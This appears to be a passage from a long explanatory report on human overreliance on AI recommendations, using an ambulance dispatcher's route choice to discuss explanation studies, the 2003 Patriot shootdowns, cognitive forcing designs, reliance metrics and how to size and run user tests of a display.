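chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss from acting on it > cost of the check.

Weir Lane has a 10% chance of being flooded. Suppose a flood there would force a 20-minute detour, making route A 17 minutes slower than choosing route B at the start. Suppose also that a glance at the image takes five seconds and would reveal a flood, if there is one, 80% of the time. The glance saves 0.10 × 0.80 × 17 = 1.4 minutes on average, which is well worth five seconds. Reading the solver's log might take an hour and would almost certainly reveal nothing.

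The maze experiments tested this account with 731 people in five studies. In the main design, each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80% of the time. The explanation was the path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on accepting wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Highlighted the path, compared with showing only the suggestion | lower in 50 × 50 mazes, no clear difference in smaller ones |
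| Highlighted the path, compared with listing the steps in words ("left, up, right") | lower in 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 mazes |
| Coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall | none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion |
| Raised the bonus per correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents | lower |

In the fifth study, people could give up part of their bonus for an explanation. They gave up more when the maze was larger and when the path was highlighted instead of written out.

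Most of these results fit the account. The written steps contained the same path as the highlighting, but they took more effort to follow and worked no better than no explanation. The evidence that explanations help more in harder mazes is weaker than it looks, because the credible intervals overlap considerably. The estimated benefit was 1.74 units on the model's scale in the largest mazes (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 in the medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08). The test of the blue path was exploratory and used a very small group.

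The account also suggests drawing a route over the aerial image instead of the road map. In the mazes, every wrong path crossed a visible wall. If the network labels a flooded street as clear, a route through it looks as good as any other on the dispatcher's road map, because the map shows only the label. On the aerial image, the dispatcher might see that the route crosses water, although dark water on a wet road is much harder to see than a line through a wall.

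### Explanations that make checking possible

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further and argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Whether it accurately describes the AI's reasoning is much less important for a single decision. The paper sorts 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed such a check. In all five tasks where it did, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but they also did when people saw the answer with a confidence level instead of an explanation, so the benefit of the explanations was unclear.

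The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, in support of their own theory. The evidence would be stronger if people who did not know the results had done the sorting.

Suppose an AI recommends one of a maze's three exits as having the shortest path from the start. Drawing the shortest path to that exit shows that it is reachable, but not whether another exit has a shorter path. Fok and Weld use their theory to predict that this explanation would not help people outperform the AI, while drawing the shortest paths to all three exits would. This supports listing routes B and C beside route A, though it is still a prediction and assumes that someone can verify that each path is the shortest to its exit.

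Failed checks are not always conclusive either. If the suggested path goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another path to the same exit. Likewise, a dispatcher who finds water on route A has shown that route A is unusable, but another route may still reach the patient.

### Where the account falls short

In the prescribing study, neither task complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias, although both should make checking take more effort. The account can also explain almost any result if researchers estimate the effort after seeing the result. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit because judging reviews was too easy and the explanations of the logic questions were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but a proper test would measure the effort before the experiment and use it to predict the result.

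People can also misjudge whether they need to check a result. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Their confidence increased without justification in about a third of cases. Someone who feels certain has little reason to open an image, even if it takes only one tap.

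### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system's classifier used criteria written by engineers, not a trained network, but the decision to fire depended on its label just as it would on a perceived fact.

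The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary explains how the first error happened. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of its flight path and because it did not answer an electronic identification signal. The aircraft's transponder had probably failed. The system's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. Poor communications also limited their knowledge of what else was in the air.

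This crew had little independent evidence to check the label against, and waiting could have killed them if the label had been right. Most of the causes of the shootdown were therefore not carelessness. According to the accident summary, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had held fire, because the plane's flight path was changing.

A US Defense Science Board task force reported in January 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriot had only nine ballistic missiles to engage, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been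 false. A low error rate per flight can therefore make an alarm seem more trustworthy than it is. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

### Counting both kinds of error

A remedy that makes people more suspicious of computed results usually also makes them reject some right ones. In an invented example, a system recommends route A to dispatchers in 1,000 calls and is wrong in 50 because the route is blocked. With one display, dispatchers accept 98% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. With a more cautious display, they accept 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Rejecting a usable route A and taking route B adds 3 minutes, while taking a blocked route A adds 17. Over the 1,000 calls, these delays total 652 minutes with the first display and 625 with the more cautious one.

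| Per 1,000 calls | First display | Cautious display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations rejected | 19 | 95 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 35 | 20 |
| Total errors | 54 | 115 |
| Minutes lost | 652 | 625 |

The cautious display more than doubles the number of errors but loses slightly less time, because accepting a flooded route wastes much more time than other errors do. If the display also took dispatchers two seconds longer per call, that would add 33 minutes and make it the worse choice. A service that measured only overreliance would see accepted wrong routes fall by 43%, but not the increase in total errors or the effect on total time.

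### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make it harder for people to accept an AI's answer quickly. Some make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's, and others make them wait for the answer or explanation. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that these designs reduced overreliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues report that they also made people rely less on correct answers, and that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

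People who commit to an answer first can still be misled by wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted medical images and then saw an AI's verdict and a heat map. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points overall, and by 9.6 among students, when it was wrong. These figures compare answers before and after the advice, so they do not show whether people who saw the advice immediately would have done worse.

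*AI Watchdog* (2026), however, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did particularly poorly with participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Another approach is to show only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network of points, a task much like the dispatcher's. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. But according to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of research on partial solutions, showing the complete solution worked even better. This fits the verification-cost account, since hiding part of a route makes it harder to check.

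Making the dispatcher wait 30 seconds would be hard to justify, because it would delay every ambulance to prevent an error in a few calls. It would be better to ask for the dispatcher's judgement while the search is running. The screen could show the image of Weir Lane without the network's label and ask "open, flooded or can't tell?" If the dispatcher can answer before the search finishes, the question adds no delay. It also gives the service a judgement that the network's label cannot have influenced.

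### Prompts when something disagrees

A prompt that appears with every decision soon becomes routine, so it makes sense to interrupt people only when there is a specific reason for doubt. Bansal and colleagues tested a display that explained only the AI's answer when its confidence about a review was above about 89%, and otherwise also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was uncertain, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer does not by itself help someone find the right one. A prompt triggered by low confidence also won't appear when the AI is confident and wrong, as networks with reasoning shortcuts often are.

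A disagreement between the dispatcher's judgement and the network's label is a more useful trigger, because it doesn't depend on the network's confidence. If the dispatcher has marked Weir Lane as flooded and the network has labelled it "open", the screen can show the image with both labels. If the search finds the same route with either label, the prompt can wait until after the call, when someone can still record the correction. Researchers have not yet tested such prompts with computed routes, so the service should count how often they interrupt people needlessly.

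### Practice, warnings and incentives

Practice on known failures can show people what the system's mistakes look like, but it can also make them trust the system too little. Cau and colleagues cite a study by Nourani and others in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much, while those who saw its weaknesses first relied too much on themselves. Training dispatchers only on flooded roads labelled "open" could therefore teach them to reject good routes. Training should mix right and wrong labels, reveal the true road condition after each answer, and tell dispatchers that errors are rarer in service than in training.

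A general warning may change where people look without making them check more. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants, people who knew that the system made errors averaged 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, compared with 48 in the control group. But they spent much less time on the pages one level up, so their total checking time was shorter. People whose instructions stressed their responsibility for the decision behaved much like the control group. Each group had only about 30 people, and individuals varied widely.

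Rewards for accuracy have a clearer effect. Besides the maze study with its 50-cent bonus, Shimabukuro (2026), in a post written with an AI assistant, reports an experiment in which paying people for accuracy raised the share of faulty answers they overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. The account is second-hand, so the exact figures are uncertain, but even with payment people followed most of the faulty advice. Dispatchers already have strong reasons to get the patient help quickly, so a few more seconds to look at the right image would probably help them more than a bonus.

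## Testing whether people decide better with the display

An image of Weir Lane beside the label "open" should help a dispatcher notice the flood. Sensible designs sometimes fail, so the ambulance service can only find out whether this one works by watching dispatchers make decisions. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, describes experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others with 3,800 participants. People who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload and anchoring on what they saw.

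### Tasks, users and baselines

The test should have the people who will use the display make decisions they face at work. Here, dispatchers should replay past calls for which crews later established which roads were open. The replay should include other waiting calls and radio traffic, because a dispatcher with a quiet room and ten minutes per call will open images that nobody opens on a busy night.

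Outside volunteers can help at an earlier stage. Before their fault-finding study, Amitai and colleagues tested whether 40 lay people could use the search tool to formulate questions.

The service then needs three baselines for the new display:

| Baseline | What happens | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The dispatcher has the images and map but no recommendation | whether the system helps |
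| System alone | The service calculates the outcome of following every recommendation | whether the person adds anything |
| Answer without explanation | The dispatcher sees only the route and its status | whether the rest of the display adds anything |

Without the last baseline, the service could credit the explanation with a gain that came from the recommendation. The service should assign displays to dispatchers at random and show every call equally often with each display, so that no display gets the easier calls.

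### Planting faults in each part

Testers should plant faults separately in perception, the problem model and the search, because a display can help people with faults in one of these but not the others.

| Part | Planted fault | What could reveal it | What counts as detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Weir Lane labelled "open" under water | the aerial image | marking the road as flooded or doubtful |
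| Problem model | a bridge's weight limit missing from the map | local knowledge, or a notice in the shift briefing | avoiding the bridge because of its limit, or reporting the omission |
| Search | a 15-minute route called "fastest" when a 12-minute one exists | a "not confirmed" label, or a comparison with the faster route | requesting another search or choosing the faster route |

The test can show half of the participants a call with the fault and the other half the same call without it. Any difference between the two groups' decisions then comes from the fault rather than from the call.

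Each fault has to leave a sign that a participant could notice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If the river rose after the aircraft took its picture, the image shows a dry road and a dispatcher can avoid the flood only by luck. Such cases should count towards the estimate of how many minutes the display saves, but not towards the detection score.

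People also make the right decision for the wrong reason. A dispatcher may correctly reject route A because of an imagined obstruction on Station Road, without noticing the flood on Weir Lane. After each rejection, testers should therefore ask the person what was wrong with the route. They should also count the faults people report in cases that have none, because someone who reports a fault every time could otherwise appear to be good at detecting them.

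For every case, the testers record the decision, the time it took and whether the dispatcher found the fault. They should also convert each decision into the number of minutes until the ambulance arrives.

### Two displays and 100 cases

Acceptance rates are easy to collect but can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, a system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly. Rejecting an answer means deciding the opposite, so rejecting a wrong answer produces a right decision.

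| | Display one | Display two |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All answers accepted | 90 | 97 |
| Right decisions | 76 + 6 = 82 | 79 + 2 = 81 |
| Overreliance: wrong answers accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Underreliance: right answers rejected | 5% | 1.25% |

With display two, people accept the system's answer in seven more cases but make one fewer right decision. A service that judged the displays by acceptance would choose display two. Judging them by accuracy alone is not much better, because the displays look almost equal. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, display one causes 4 + 5 × 14 = 74 units of harm and display two causes 1 + 5 × 18 = 91.

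### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers have not settled on a definition of appropriate reliance, as Fok and Weld point out. A common one is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as telling the two apart and acting on the difference. In the example, people accept right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones with display one, but only about 9 points more often with display two. Someone who accepted answers at random would show no gap.

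Schemmer and colleagues object that acceptance can be a coincidence. A dispatcher who had already chosen route A did not rely on the system when it recommended the same route. Their participants therefore decide first, then see the system's answer, and then may change their minds. Two ratios describe what happens when the person and the system disagree:

relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after a right answer / all wrong first decisions followed by a right answer

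relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite a wrong answer / all right first decisions followed by a wrong answer

The 100 cases do not include first decisions, so the table above is not enough to compute these ratios. Suppose the testers had collected first decisions and found that people alone were right in 60 of the 80 cases that the system got right and in 12 of the 20 that it got wrong. Suppose also that people never abandoned a decision that the system confirmed.

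| | Display one | Display two |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 16 of 20 = 80% | 19 of 20 = 95% |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 12 = 50% | 2 of 12 = 17% |
| Switch fraction | 22 of 32 = 69% | 29 of 32 = 91% |

The switch fraction, one of the measures in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. Like acceptance, it rises when people adopt more of the system's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. The two ratios separate the right answers from the wrong ones. They also show that display one misled people in only 6 of the 14 wrong answers they accepted. In the other 8, they had already made the same mistake on their own.

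Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the system together outperform either alone. Both displays meet that condition. People using them made 82 and 81 right decisions out of 100, compared with 80 for the system alone and 72 for people alone. But a margin of one or two decisions could easily be chance, and the condition doesn't show how differently the displays work, so a service should report both ratios as well.

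Some decisions are numbers, such as how long a crew will be unavailable. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (system's estimate − first estimate)

A dispatcher who expects 20 minutes, sees the system's estimate of 12 and settles on 14 gives the advice a weight of 6/8, or 0.75. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures describe how much people rely on a system, not whether they should. Testers have to look at good and bad advice separately to judge whether people should rely on it.

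Experiments confirm that a single combined score for reliance can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

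Asking for a first decision is a form of cognitive forcing, so the main comparison should not include this step unless the finished display will. A separate group can supply the first decisions.

### What planted faults do to the result

Planting faults gives testers enough errors to study, with a known cause for each. But it also changes how often the system is wrong, which can reverse the conclusion about whether a display helps, as in the house-price experiment.

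Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment also needs such a correction. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Highlighting the words behind the advice raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% and 69.5%). With the highlighting, people's final answers were right 56.3% of the time, slightly more often than their own answers without advice (53.9%) and the advice itself (50%).

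The picture changes at the model's usual accuracy. If people's first decisions were equally accurate for right and wrong advice, they would end up correct about 72% of the time after right advice and 37% after wrong advice. With advice that is right 86% of the time, that gives

0.86 × 0.72 + 0.14 × 0.37 = 67%.

People would do much better than on their own, but far worse than the model.

The two invented displays need the same correction. Display one produces more right decisions than display two only if the system is wrong in more than about 16% of cases. At an error rate of 5%, display one would produce 91.8% right decisions and display two 94.3%, while following the system every time would produce 95%. Testers should therefore recalculate every result at the error rate they expect in use, and then weigh the errors by how serious they are.

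Recalculation assumes that people behave the same at the error rates in the test and in service, which is doubtful. A dispatcher who has just caught three flooded roads that the system mislabeled will look hard at the fourth image. In service, the same dispatcher may see only correct labels for a week and check less carefully. A test with many faults can therefore make overreliance look rarer than it will be. Using obvious faults or telling participants to look for mistakes has a similar effect.

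One remedy is to start with a long series of calls at the natural error rate and include many faults only afterwards. The first part shows whether people check when they have little reason to, and the second gives enough data on each kind of fault. Participants should know that the system can be wrong, as they would in service, but not how many faults the test contains. The whole test should take place in a simulator, because a planted fault in a live call could send a crew into deep water.

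### How many trials the test needs

Suppose the answer-only baseline has an overreliance of 70% and the service wants to detect a fall to 50%. With p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0.5 and p̄ = 0.6 for their average, the usual formula for the number of wrong-answer trials per condition is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 93.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the displays do not differ. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real, to 80%.

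Only trials in which the system is wrong count towards the 93. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases, the test needs 93 / 0.20 = 465 trials per condition, and if it is wrong in 5%, the test needs 1,860. Planting faults in half of the cases reduces the number to 186. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 70% to 60%, takes 356 wrong-answer trials per condition. Testing faults in perception, the problem model and the search separately takes 93 trials per condition for each type of fault.

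The test also needs enough trials in which the system's answer is right to show whether the display makes people too suspicious. Detecting a rise in underreliance (rejecting right answers) from 5% to 10% takes about 435 such trials per condition. The 465 trials at the natural error rate include only 372 of them, so a test large enough to detect a fall in overreliance could still miss a doubling of underreliance.

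These numbers assume that every answer comes from a different person. Ten answers from one dispatcher contain less information than one answer from each of ten dispatchers, because someone who never opens images will miss every flood that only an image could reveal. If each person answers m wrong-answer trials and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the required number of trials grows to

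n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If each dispatcher completes ten such trials and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The test then needs about 261 wrong-answer trials, or 27 dispatchers per condition instead of 10. Longer sessions reduce the number of dispatchers needed, but at that correlation each condition still needs at least 19.

Few ambulance services can spare that many dispatchers. Instead, each dispatcher can use both displays on different calls, with half the dispatchers starting on each display. Comparing each dispatcher's decisions on the two displays removes much of the variation between people, but habits carry over, so someone who learned to check the image with one display may keep doing so with the other.

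If 40 dispatchers all see images of the same five flooded roads, the test provides a lot of evidence about those five images but little about floods in general. The analysis should allow for differences between cases as well as between people.

### Ratings and prediction tasks

A questionnaire is much cheaper than 465 trials, which is partly why questionnaires are popular. But satisfaction can rise without any change in decisions, as it did in the family-planning study.

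Stated trust is an equally poor substitute. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people rated their trust in the system 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, although their behaviour had changed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less reliance. A display that gets dispatchers to open the image could therefore score worse on a trust questionnaire.

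In a prediction task, participants guess what the system will answer. Schemmer and colleagues cite work that links this ability to better reliance, and developers may also learn from the task whether people have understood the rules. But the task doesn't test whether people check the facts the system uses, which a dispatcher's job requires. A dispatcher can correctly predict that the system will choose route A whenever its three roads are labelled open, and still not notice that Weir Lane is under water.

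Ratings can still show that a display is confusing or that people would avoid using it. Designers can use them to revise the display before the main test, but not to approve it.

### How rarely researchers test people

Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2017 and June 2025. The studies use symbols such as rules, logic or programs to explain or constrain neural networks, and 123 of them describe hybrid designs. They describe studies with human participants as "scarce" and "comparatively rare", and recommend user studies, or test procedures built around auditors, for high-stakes uses.

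The review gives no count, so its finding can't be expressed as a percentage. It may also exaggerate the shortage of user tests, because it covers the main conferences on machine learning, logic and computer vision but none devoted to human-computer interaction, where many experiments with people appear. Schemmer and colleagues' paper, for example, appeared at a conference on intelligent user interfaces that the review leaves out. Still, the review covers the conferences where researchers propose most of these methods, so a buyer should not assume that a published explanation method has been tested with users.

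### Approving a design and monitoring it

The service should set its limits before the test, while nobody knows which display they would favour.

| Before approval | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Do patients get help sooner than with the answer alone? | average minutes, recalculated at the expected error rate |
| Does the combination beat the person alone and the system alone? | all three results on the same cases |
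| Do dispatchers find each kind of fault? | separate detection rates for perception, problem model and search, with false alarms |
| Do they still accept right answers? | underreliance below the agreed limit |
| Does the benefit hold on a bad night? | results for busy periods, night images and new staff |
| Was the test large enough? | numbers of people, cases and wrong answers, and an analysis that allows for repeated answers |

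A supplier's file will also contain other claims. Mättas and colleagues label the evidence in their survey as measured, formal, claimed or not evaluated. If the supplier's claims had the same labels, an approver could see at a glance, for instance, that a proof covers the route calculation but that nobody has tested the effect on dispatchers.

Approval applies to the version that the service tested. Stan and colleagues recommend recording which rules and exceptions were active at each decision, and watching for changes in the system's explanations over time. For the dispatcher's system, monitoring could look like this:

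| Record in use | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the network, map, rules, solver and display | any change | repeat the parts of the test that the change could affect |
| Labels and the road conditions crews find | more errors than at approval, overall or at night | warn dispatchers and check a new sample of labels |
| Result status, optimality gap and failed checks | more timeouts or unconfirmed results | review the time limit and the solver |
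| Decision, time taken, images opened and reasons for overrides | acceptance rises while labels get no better | run a simulator session with planted faults |
| Arrival times and incidents | delays after accepted or rejected recommendations | review the case with the dispatcher and the model's maintainers |

Someone has to be responsible for each row, with a threshold for acting and the authority to withdraw the display. The logs will contain patients' addresses, so the service also needs rules on who may read the logs and how long to keep them.

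Ordinary records are more likely to show that a dispatcher accepted a flooded route than that a dispatcher rejected an open one. If a dispatcher accepts route A and it is flooded, the crew reports the water, but if the dispatcher rejects route A, no crew drives there and nobody finds out whether it was open. The service should therefore check the road conditions on a random sample of rejected routes soon after the call.
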